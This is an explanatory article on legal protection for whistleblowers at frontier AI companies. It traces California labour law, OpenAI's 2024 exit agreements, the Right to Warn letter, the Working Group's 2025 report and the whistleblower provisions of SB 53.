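# Whistleblower protection for AI company employees: California's 2025 frontier AI policy report and the law that followed

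## Background: California whistleblower law, the Working Group and SB 53

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who discloses wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to someone such as a manager, regulator or journalist. Retaliation is punishing someone for a disclosure, for example by dismissing or demoting them. Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation only for certain disclosures to certain recipients.

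These laws are a poor fit for people who work at the companies building the most advanced AI systems, because much of what they might want to warn about is legal. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees published an open letter, known as the Right to Warn letter, asking for more freedom to raise such concerns. A year later, an expert group convened by California Governor Gavin Newsom suggested that lawmakers consider protecting people who disclose AI risks even when nobody has broken a law. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which gives that protection to some employees.

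Legal protection matters because employment in California, as in almost every American state, is "at will" by default. Either side can end it at any time, and the employer can do so for any reason the law doesn't forbid, as it forbids race or pregnancy. An employee who loses their job after reporting a danger therefore has a claim only if a statute or court-made rule covers that report.

### Section 1102.5 and its gap

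California's general whistleblower statute, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, bars employers from retaliating against an employee who discloses information with "reasonable cause to believe" that it reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). Reasonable cause is an objective test, so the belief needs a sound basis, but it can turn out to be wrong. The employee may go to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem, but the statute does not list journalists.

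The section also bars company policies that prevent such reports, and it protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, a model workplace notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, states that an employer that retaliates can owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation and may also have to reinstate the person and pay lost wages. These protections are fairly generous by American standards, but they all depend on a violation of law.

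Suppose that in early 2025 an engineer at an AI company tests a new model and finds that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Her managers read the results and release the model anyway, which no statute or regulation forbids. She tells the state Attorney General, and the company fires her. Although she went to a proper authority, Section 1102.5 probably does not protect her, because it covers reports of suspected legal violations, such as unpaid overtime, and she had no reason to think the release was illegal.

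Related rules do not help her much. The Labor Commissioner's Office also treats reports of unsafe working conditions as whistleblowing, but only when employees' safety is at stake, and a pathogen recipe endangers the public. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, tells employers that firing someone for reporting violations would likely be wrongful termination even without the statute, but this protection also requires a violation.

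In a letter that appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the groups that sponsored the bill argued that a safety hazard in an established industry usually violates some existing rule, so an employee who reports it is already protected. Because AI was a newer industry with few such rules, an employee could report an equally serious hazard, and the report could be just as useful, but the employee would have no protection.

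Business groups disagreed that there was a gap worth filling. In a letter reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), CalChamber and two technology trade associations wrote that existing protections were "intentionally tied to actions that are illegal". They argued that this lets employers and employees know which reports are protected, whereas researchers working on something new may honestly disagree about what is risky. This is a fair point about clarity, and it recurs whenever anyone tries to draft a broader law. The letter's claim that current law already covers AI safety is weaker. Current law protects AI employees who report illegal acts, but not an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law. The groups also credited the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act with protecting reports of dangers to public health, but that act's whistleblower section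 covers fraud, mostly at publicly traded companies. The public health language is in the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees.

### Frontier models and the people who know about them

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can run many applications. Frontier models are the most capable of them. The enacted text of SB 53, available in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model more precisely, as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained, or begun training, such a model. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that,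 together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

The company that trains a model is the first to test it, and may use it internally for some time before anyone outside knows it exists. After that, outsiders mostly see what the company chooses to publish. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for what developers did to reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. These scores measure openness, not safety, so a company with a low score could still be careful, but an outsider could not tell.

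Governments are in a similar position. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analyst wrote that most public bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these systems without information from insiders. A legal duty to publish test results helps, but the company still writes the document. The people who ran a test are the most likely to notice if the company leaves out a bad result.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

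California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener carried in 2024. It applied to models that crossed the same 10^26 threshold and cost over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, build in the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and created a state board to oversee the rules. It would also have protected employees who reported noncompliance to the Labor Commissioner or the Attorney General.

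Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and that it lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of where the technology was going. He did not object to the whistleblower clauses.

The same day, Newsom named three people to help work out a replacement: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). They became the co-leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047, as Fortune (2024) reported, and ran an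 AI startup that had raised $230 million. With her as a co-lead, it would be hard to dismiss anything the group said in favour of whistleblowers as another attempt by SB 1047's supporters.

The Working Group published a draft report on 18 March 2025, took comments, and published the final report on 17 June. Bommasani and colleagues wrote it with the co-leads and stated that it "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation". The report sets out eight principles, most of them about getting more information from developers, and whistleblower protection appears in the sixth.

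Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. By late March, the bill included plans for a public computing cluster for researchers, called CalCompute, and protections for employees of large AI developers who reported severe risks. It did not yet require developers to publish anything about safety. In June, Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, still described it as a whistleblower bill. Amendments on 8 July, three weeks after the final report, added the duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

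SB 53's whistleblower section was in the bill almost three months before the Working Group's final report, and SB 1047 had contained a version of it the year before. SB 53's sponsors later presented the section as carrying out the Working Group's recommendation, in a letter quoted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The report gave the idea respectable backing from a group the Governor had picked himself, but it looks much more like the source of the bill's disclosure duties than of its whistleblower section.

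The votes listed on LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *CA SB53* (2025), fit this reading. On 28 May the Senate passed the version covering whistleblowers and computing by 37 votes to 0. The Assembly passed the much larger bill on 12 September, 59 to 7, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day, 29 to 8. Roll calls do not record motives, and the later bill differed in many ways. Still, the Senate Judiciary Committee had received no opposition letters in April, when whistleblower protection was half of the bill.

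Opposition to the bill led to amendments on 5 September 2025. These dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and the California Governor's Office (2025) said it built on the report's recommendations. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

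The advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. The supporters listed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection include the state labour federation, Common Sense Media, the University of California and The Signals Network, a charity that assists whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major frontier developer among the supporters, and it wrote in its letter that the bill would provide "clear whistleblower protections", among other things. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill outright. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it further.

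The Chamber of Progress complained that the definition of catastrophic risk left room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators". Its letter deserves some caution because it also criticizes a $100 million computing-cost threshold that was no longer in the bill.

The legislature acknowledged the Working Group's influence in the findings at the start of SB 53. One finding is that the group "has recommended sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence". Another reads: "Whistleblower protections and public-facing information sharing are key instruments to increase transparency." This repeats the Working Group's sixth principle almost word for word but omits third-party evaluations. Mandatory audits had also been removed from the bill by the time it passed.

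### What SB 53 requires of developers

SB 53 puts four main duties on companies, and the heavier ones apply only to large frontier developers. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report covers basics such as intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Every frontier developer must also report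 critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large one may not mislead about whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers.

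None of this bans the release of a dangerous model, but it creates laws that a developer can break, which changes the engineer's position under the old statute. If her employer is a large frontier developer whose framework commits it to holding back a model like hers, the release is now a violation, and Section 1102.5 protects her for reporting it whatever her job is. SB 53 expressly preserves that protection. But if the framework contains no such commitment and the company has been honest about its test results, the release is as legal as it was before. She would then have to rely on Section 1107.1, which SB 53 added to the Labor Code. It protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk even without a violation, but only if they come from employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents.

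## The 2024 Right to Warn letter and the exit agreements behind it

Most of the people who first asked for this kind of protection were current or former OpenAI employees. They were unhappy with both the law and their contracts. In spring 2024, it emerged that OpenAI had been making departing employees choose between their freedom to criticise the company and a large part of their pay.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

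In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they had led the team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike said he was worried that the company had moved away from a culture of safety, but most former employees said nothing. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper's Vox story *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) attributed their silence to OpenAI's exit agreement, which Piper had seen. A non-disparagement clause forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and the agreement also forbade them to acknowledge that it existed.

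Companies often pay departing staff for their silence, usually with severance they would not otherwise get. OpenAI instead threatened to take back pay that employees had already earned. Startups give staff much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes the employee's own, over time. Anyone who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, or signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars. The blogger Hasnain quotes a separation letter from Vox's follow-up story. The letter gave people 60 days to sign a "release of claims agreement" to keep their equity. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's version also included the non-disparagement clause.

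Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He had joined the company in 2022 as a governance researcher, and it asked him to forecast AI progress. He told the New York Times, in a story that the NZ Herald reprinted, that he had urged chief executive Sam Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had seemed to agree but little had changed. Kokotajlo quit in April 2024, prepared to lose all his vested equity, which was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of what he owned. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, but he could not reveal what he had learned there because, as Gazetteer SF reported, the company's confidentiality agreements still applied to him.

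OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kokotajlo's account, because his 60 days had probably not run out when the story appeared. But people close to the company told Piper that the statement was a change from the policy as they had understood it.

Altman admitted the next day that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it. Vox then obtained company documents signed by Altman and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. The signatures made Altman's denial harder to believe, but they don't establish what he knew, because executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

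On 23 May, six days after Piper's story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested equity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, except where OpenAI had agreed not to criticise them in return. It said it would take the language out of future exit papers, and Kwon apologised.

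The terms of the release varied. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected accounts from people who had received it in *OpenAI #8* (2024). OpenAI released some of them outright but told others only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, a weaker commitment, since intentions can change. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, noticed that OpenAI had freed him from the clause but not from the rule against mentioning it, so he asked for permission to say he was free. Still, Piper was confident that the release was broad, because all of the half-dozen or so former employees she had been in touch with later told her they had received one. Kokotajlo's lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, said Kokotajlo got his equity back too.

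OpenAI kept some financial leverage because employees could sell their equity only with its permission. CNBC found that in at least two sales, the company had limited former employees to selling $2 million each and current employees to $10 million. OpenAI also kept its confidentiality agreements. Beth Barnes, a former employee who had signed the exit agreement, thought these discouraged criticism more than the non-disparagement clause did, because most of what insiders might criticise is what they saw at work. After May 2024, former employees could criticise OpenAI without risking their equity, but still could not safely disclose confidential evidence to support their criticism.

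### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Some of OpenAI's contract terms may also have been illegal. On 1 July 2024, a lawyer for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices investment markets, about a complaint they had filed there. It relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17, which prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the agency's staff about a possible securities violation. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024). That site also promotes a book by the whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, but its list of his allegations is useful:

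- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even where the terms broke securities law.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that federal law offers to whistleblowers.

These rewards are 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when the penalties in a successful case exceed $1 million, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). Someone who has signed away the right to these rewards has much less reason to risk a career by reporting. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement and to make it hand over every contract containing a nondisclosure clause, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask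 SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024).

Senator Chuck Grassley (2024), a Republican who has long worked on whistleblower law, followed up in a letter to Altman on 1 August. He asked whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how often employees had asked permission to talk to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, and that it had voided the non-disparagement terms in May and updated its documents. It did not say whether employees had ever needed consent to speak to regulators. Grassley's staff had already requested the agreements and had not received them, according to *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a Washington Post story that ran in the Press Herald.

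No public outcome of the complaint is known as of December 2026. The SEC may still have acted on it, since the agency would not tell Reuters whether the complaint existed. Debevoise reports that the agency has given less priority to cases under this rule, although it has not abandoned them. In May 2026 the SEC fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from reporting, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

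Even a complete victory would have solved only part of the problem, because Rule 21F-17 protects people who talk to the SEC about securities violations. An employee might be able to use it if a company lied to investors about safety, but not if the company released a dangerous model without misleading them. SB 53 later protected certain disclosures and banned frontier developers from using contracts to block them.

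### What the letter asked for

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's reversal, Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were from Google DeepMind. Of the seven who gave their names, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left DeepMind. The seventh, Neel Nanda, still worked at DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic. The six anonymous signatories were four current and two former OpenAI employees. Three of the best-known researchers in AI, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

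No current OpenAI employee signed by name. Kokotajlo told the Times that they feared retaliation. Nanda, the only current employee of any of the companies to sign by name, wrote that he had nothing to warn about at either of his employers and wanted to show that the demand was not just about OpenAI. The thirteen signers were a tiny share of everyone who had worked at these companies, so the letter shows that some insiders felt silenced but not how many.

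The signatories say that advanced AI carries serious risks, from entrenched inequality to human extinction, and that the companies themselves have acknowledged these risks. They argue that the companies know a lot about the risks that outsiders don't, have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and have only weak duties to share what they know with governments. Until there is effective oversight, current and former employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking to anyone except their employer, and the law is little help: "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". Many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

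Hilton gave a more ordinary example than extinction. OpenAI had published a safety plan, its Preparedness Framework, which he considered well drafted. But the company was under commercial pressure and might not give staff enough time to carry it out properly. Breaking a voluntary promise like this was not generally a crime, so an employee who noticed could complain only to the company.

The letter asks companies to commit to four principles. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticizing it over risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits. This principle was clearly aimed at OpenAI's exit agreements.

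Under the second principle, companies would provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators, and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Raising concerns with the board alone might not be enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, said he had received a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, and that the company later told him the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information. Mowshowitz, who summarised this account, stressed that it was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story.

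Under the third principle, companies would support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the same three recipients or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.

Under the fourth principle, which goes furthest, a company would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accept that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, they say, employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public. An employee could therefore give confidential test results to a newspaper if the proper channel had failed, and perhaps also if the company had never created one.

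All four principles are voluntary commitments for companies to make, as VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* (2024) correctly described them. The letter does not call for a whistleblower statute, even though it criticizes existing legal protections. However, Kokotajlo and his allies told the Times that they wanted lawmakers to regulate AI companies, and Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he was considering both lawsuits and legislation. The Working Group later cited the letter in its report advising lawmakers.

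### How companies and critics responded

OpenAI said that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee led by board members and the company's safety leaders. OpenAI did not commit to any of the four principles in this response. The hotline covers part of the second, but the signatories also wanted a way to raise concerns with people outside the company. Google declined to comment to the Times, and DeepMind did not immediately respond to Axios.

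Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, wrote on an online forum that Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, though it had never tied them to vested equity. McCandlish said the company had been removing the terms since 1 June and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. The removals began three days before the letter, so the OpenAI scandal seems a likelier cause than the letter. McCandlish also wrote that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention these terms. Someone replied that this was false and that the agreements they had seen plainly forbade it.

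Some journalists thought the letter lacked detail. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), Casey Newton noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific allegation to the Times, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied this at the time. Newton accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of specifics. That is plausible, but it also meant that outsiders could not tell whether the signatories were holding back something alarming or had little to reveal.

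The most serious objection came from Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI. In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, he agreed that whistleblowers need some form of protection, but thought that disclosing a frontier lab's confidential information could be "outright dangerous". A leak could help a rival or a hostile government copy a model, or show criminals how to misuse it. Achiam argued that the letter would let safety staff disclose whatever they liked on their own judgement. Researchers had been free to discuss the dangers of AI in public for years, he wrote, because they kept their employers' secrets. If they started disclosing those secrets, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

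Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. This is encouraging, but it answers only part of Achiam's argument, because objecting to a launch in a meeting is very different from giving the company's documents to a reporter.

The Right to Warn letter would limit disclosure by requiring employees to use an adequate internal process where one existed and to avoid revealing more than necessary. According to Mowshowitz, Saunders and Ziegler said the aim was to get companies to build a process that people would use. A company could keep its secrets by building one that worked.

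Achiam instead proposed protecting discussion of risk that uses no confidential material. This would not help the engineer who found the pathogen risk. She could warn the public without publishing the recipe, but she would still have to reveal her test result, which is confidential.

The letter doesn't say what makes a process "adequate", how anyone would know it had failed, or who would decide. In practice the employee would often decide. They might be wrong, and nobody can take back a leak. Mowshowitz thought that Achiam was exaggerating but that the fourth principle still went too far. He preferred that companies adopt only the other three, and that an employee who saw a true emergency break the rules and accept the consequences. He still thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist that employee. Ideally, he wrote, a regulator would receive the information in confidence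 if the company's own process failed. SB 53 is closer to this idea than to the fourth principle, since it protects reports to the state Attorney General and federal authorities but not to the public.

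## What the Working Group said about whistleblowers

The Working Group mentioned the Right to Warn letter in only one sentence of its final report, near the start of Section 3.3, "Protecting Whistleblowers". Bommasani and colleagues note there that several current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter in 2024, but they don't describe its four principles or say whether they agree with them. The rest of the section, about a page in a report of roughly 50, is a guide to the choices involved in writing a whistleblower law.

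### Why a chapter on transparency covers whistleblowers

Section 3.3 is part of a chapter on getting more information about AI models from the companies that build them. Most of what the public knows comes from the developers, who disclose it by choice, by industry custom or because a law requires it. Outside researchers can add to this by testing models, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so researchers risk bans or legal action. Employees can sometimes see how a company decided to release a model, which outsiders can't see even with full access to the model.

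Employees may know things that their company never published, or know that something it did publish is wrong. Under the report's sixth principle, whistleblower protections can increase transparency "above and beyond" what developers disclose. The report's general approach, "trust but verify", includes checking what companies do publish. Policymakers draw on developers' expertise but make sure that someone can test their claims.

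Suppose the company that fired the engineer had published a summary saying its tests found no serious pathogen risk. She ran the tests, so she would know the summary was false. Outside researchers might discover this too, but probably only after the model was released. The Working Group also proposes a system for reporting harmful incidents, but it would mostly collect reports of events that happen once a model is in use.

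The best evidence for this argument is in another chapter, which covers the history of tobacco and oil. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies told the public that the science was uncertain. Much of the truth came out through lawsuits, which the largest companies settled in 1998, more than 40 years after studies linked smoking to lung cancer. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

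Bommasani and colleagues use these cases to argue for disclosure and independent evaluation, though they say AI companies may not behave the same way. In both industries, people inside the companies knew what the public did not, but this doesn't prove that legal protection would have made them speak up sooner. Section 3.3 gives no example of a whistleblower from any industry, so its case rests more on plausible reasoning than on evidence that whistleblower protection laws work.

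### The choices a law would have to make

Bommasani and colleagues base their list of choices on the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, the federal law for government employees. They define whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation for people, "generally employees", who report misconduct, illegal activity, fraud or other wrongdoing. This definition is conventional but awkward for AI. An engineer might report a dangerous model that her managers released because they honestly thought its benefits outweighed the danger. She would be reporting a risk, and it isn't obvious that anyone has done wrong.

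Most existing whistleblower protections cover all of an organisation's employees, especially in the private sector, though federal law has separate statutes for most civil servants, the military and the intelligence agencies. The Working Group says the "central question" for AI is whether to protect other people too, such as contractors. Covering them could make companies more accountable, but it would also cost more, because developers may need additional reporting channels and legal arrangements. The Working Group does not say which consideration should take priority.

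In *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which wants much stronger protections, disputes the argument about cost. It says that most of the AI companies in question already comply with the European Union's whistleblower directive. The directive requires companies with more than 50 employees to run internal reporting channels, and it covers suppliers, shareholders and unpaid advisers as well as staff. OpenAI and Meta also have public channels for raising concerns, which the group thinks they could easily extend to the United States.

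That is a good answer on the cost of channels, though a company would still take on a new legal risk whenever it ended a contractor's work. The group's claim that the Working Group called for protecting "few individuals" is less convincing, because the report treats covering all employees as the normal starting point. SB 53's protection for reports of danger is much narrower, covering only some safety staff.

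To be protected, a whistleblower usually has to report on a covered subject and follow the required procedure. On the first requirement, Bommasani and colleagues cite Michelle Nie's *Governments Need to Protect AI Industry Whistleblowers* (2025) for its survey of whistleblower laws in several jurisdictions, including US federal law and European Union law. The survey found that many of these laws focus on violations of the law. The Right to Warn letter had made the same complaint, but its signatories had a stake in the issue. By citing Nie, the Working Group could make the point without relying on them.

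The report's only example is a company that releases a model without following the procedure in its own safety policy. This may be clearly risky without breaking any law. Jacob Hilton had a very similar worry about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The report concludes that policymakers "may consider protections that cover a broader range of activities", and that these could draw on the idea of "good faith" reporting in fields such as cybersecurity.

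The source for "good faith" is a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, which proposes a safe harbour for outside researchers who test AI systems. These researchers want to avoid bans and lawsuits for probing a model, while an employee wants to avoid losing her job for reporting what she learned at work. Both should be acting honestly, but the comparison doesn't establish how strong an employee's evidence must be, which is one of the hardest parts of writing such a law. The AI Whistleblower Initiative praised the Working Group for calling for a threshold of good faith, although the report only mentions good faith as something lawmakers might draw on.

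Bommasani and colleagues say a whistleblower's report could go to, for example, a company's board or a designated government body. They add that there may be established channels for sending information securely and perhaps anonymously. They also cite the EU's AI Act, which lets people complain to the authorities that supervise products on the market. They argue that a clear process would help hold companies to account while protecting trade secrets and keeping dangerous information from people who might misuse it. This partly answers Joshua Achiam's objection that disclosures from frontier labs could be dangerous, because a report to a secure government office is much less likely to help a rival or a criminal than a leak to a newspaper.

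Section 3.3 doesn't discuss going to journalists or the public, even as a last resort. The AI Whistleblower Initiative considers this a critical gap, because an employee may believe that harm is imminent and that the official channels have failed. The omission is a little odd because the rest of the chapter says that policy should often favour public disclosure, since citizens, journalists and academics tend to notice harms first. One reasonable ground for treating the two cases differently is that a company can remove dangerous details before publishing, whereas an employee who passes on internal documents in a hurry may not. The Working Group doesn't make this argument, so it gives lawmakers no help with the most contentious demand in the letter.

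The section ends with its thinnest part, on how far existing law reaches. Citing Nie again and Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowing* (2025), the report says that existing protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones. Private companies build most foundation models, so the people who know most about them tend to have the weaker protection. But public-sector protections sometimes extend to private employees when the government buys AI from their company, according to Nie's article. The report also quotes Wu on how whistleblowers can expose misconduct and "systemic risks", which supports the general case for protecting them but not any particular rule.

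### How firm the recommendation is

"May consider" is weak language, since a legislature could follow the advice by holding one hearing on the subject and then doing nothing. Bommasani and colleagues are more direct elsewhere. They "recommend" that policymakers concentrate on the risks AI adds to those of earlier technologies, and they "caution against" using ordinary measures of company size to decide which companies a law covers. They chose not to make a similarly direct recommendation to protect people who report dangers that break no law.

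The sixth principle, in the executive summary, is stronger because it lists whistleblower protections among the "key instruments" for increasing transparency. But it doesn't specify the kind of protections, so a law covering only reports of illegal acts would also be consistent with it. The support for covering more than illegal acts comes from the single sentence in Section 3.3.

People read the draft report differently when it came out in March 2025. The news site CalMatters accurately reported that the group had suggested lawmakers "consider" whistleblower rules. Encode (2025), one of SB 53's sponsors, announced that the report's recommendations on whistleblowers and outside audits included key provisions of SB 1047. Encode's announcement described the subject matter fairly but made the report sound more like an endorsement than it was. The group said in both the draft and the final version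 that it was not arguing for or against any bill.

Others wished the group had gone further. Daniel Kokotajlo told CalMatters that he wanted "more specific proposals" but that discussing these things at all was still progress. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chaired an advocacy group that had sponsored AI bills, complained that the draft mostly urged California to wait and see and gave lawmakers little direction.

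Stein's criticism describes Section 3.3 fairly, but a cautious report could be more useful politically than a bold one. Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association praised the draft for its care in surveying existing law, though the association later opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), cited the Working Group's section, and the support SB 53 had won from some prominent opponents of SB 1047, as signs of unusual agreement. LawAI is a research group that favours such legislation, so it had some reason to emphasise the agreement. But the industry would probably have been less relaxed about a report that told the state exactly what to enact.

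State Senator Scott Wiener said at the time that his office was considering which of the report's recommendations to add to SB 53. There was little to add on whistleblowers, because the bill's proposal was already more detailed than anything in the report.

### What footnote 6 sets aside

In a footnote to Section 3.3, Bommasani and colleagues write that they "deliberately avoid" discussing how to enforce whistleblower protections and how these protections interact with contracts such as non-disclosure agreements. They acknowledge that both are "essential considerations in designing whistleblower policy".

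Contracts such as OpenAI's exit agreements prompted the Right to Warn letter. A law could bar the engineer's company from firing her for reporting the pathogen risk but still let it sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. Such a law would not help someone who has already left, for whom the contract is the main threat.

The Working Group was well placed to know this. The footnote cites a 1998 law review article by Jodi Short about companies' use of non-disclosure agreements to silence whistleblowers. The experts who reviewed the draft included Lawrence Lessig, the lawyer who had represented Kokotajlo against OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed the letter. Their advice is not public, and the report does not explain why the group left the subject out. The group may simply have lacked space or expertise, as it was writing about AI policy in general and the enforcement of employment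 law is a specialised field.

The omission of enforcement was just as serious. Beri and Baker (2026) assembled a dataset of past whistleblowing cases and found that whistleblowers suffered retaliation in 57 to 67 percent of them and career damage in 43 to 57 percent. These figures may overstate the risk of an ordinary complaint, because a concern that a manager quietly fixes is unlikely to become a known case. But they suggest that retaliation is common enough for an employee to care a great deal about who has to prove the reason for a dismissal, how long a claim takes, and how much the company might pay.

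The AI Whistleblower Initiative criticised the Working Group for overlooking enforcement. It argued that California's maximum penalty of $10,000 per violation is too small when staff at frontier companies often earn several hundred thousand dollars a year. It also wanted a stronger rule requiring employers to prove that a dismissal was not retaliation. Both demands are reasonable, but footnote 6 shows that the Working Group left enforcement out on purpose.

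### From the draft to the final report

The Working Group invited comments on its draft until 8 April 2025 and received more than 60, with at least a quarter each from academia, business and civil society. In a closing chapter, Bommasani and colleagues say that commenters paid specific attention to the discussion of whistleblowers, including how new protections would relate to existing ones.

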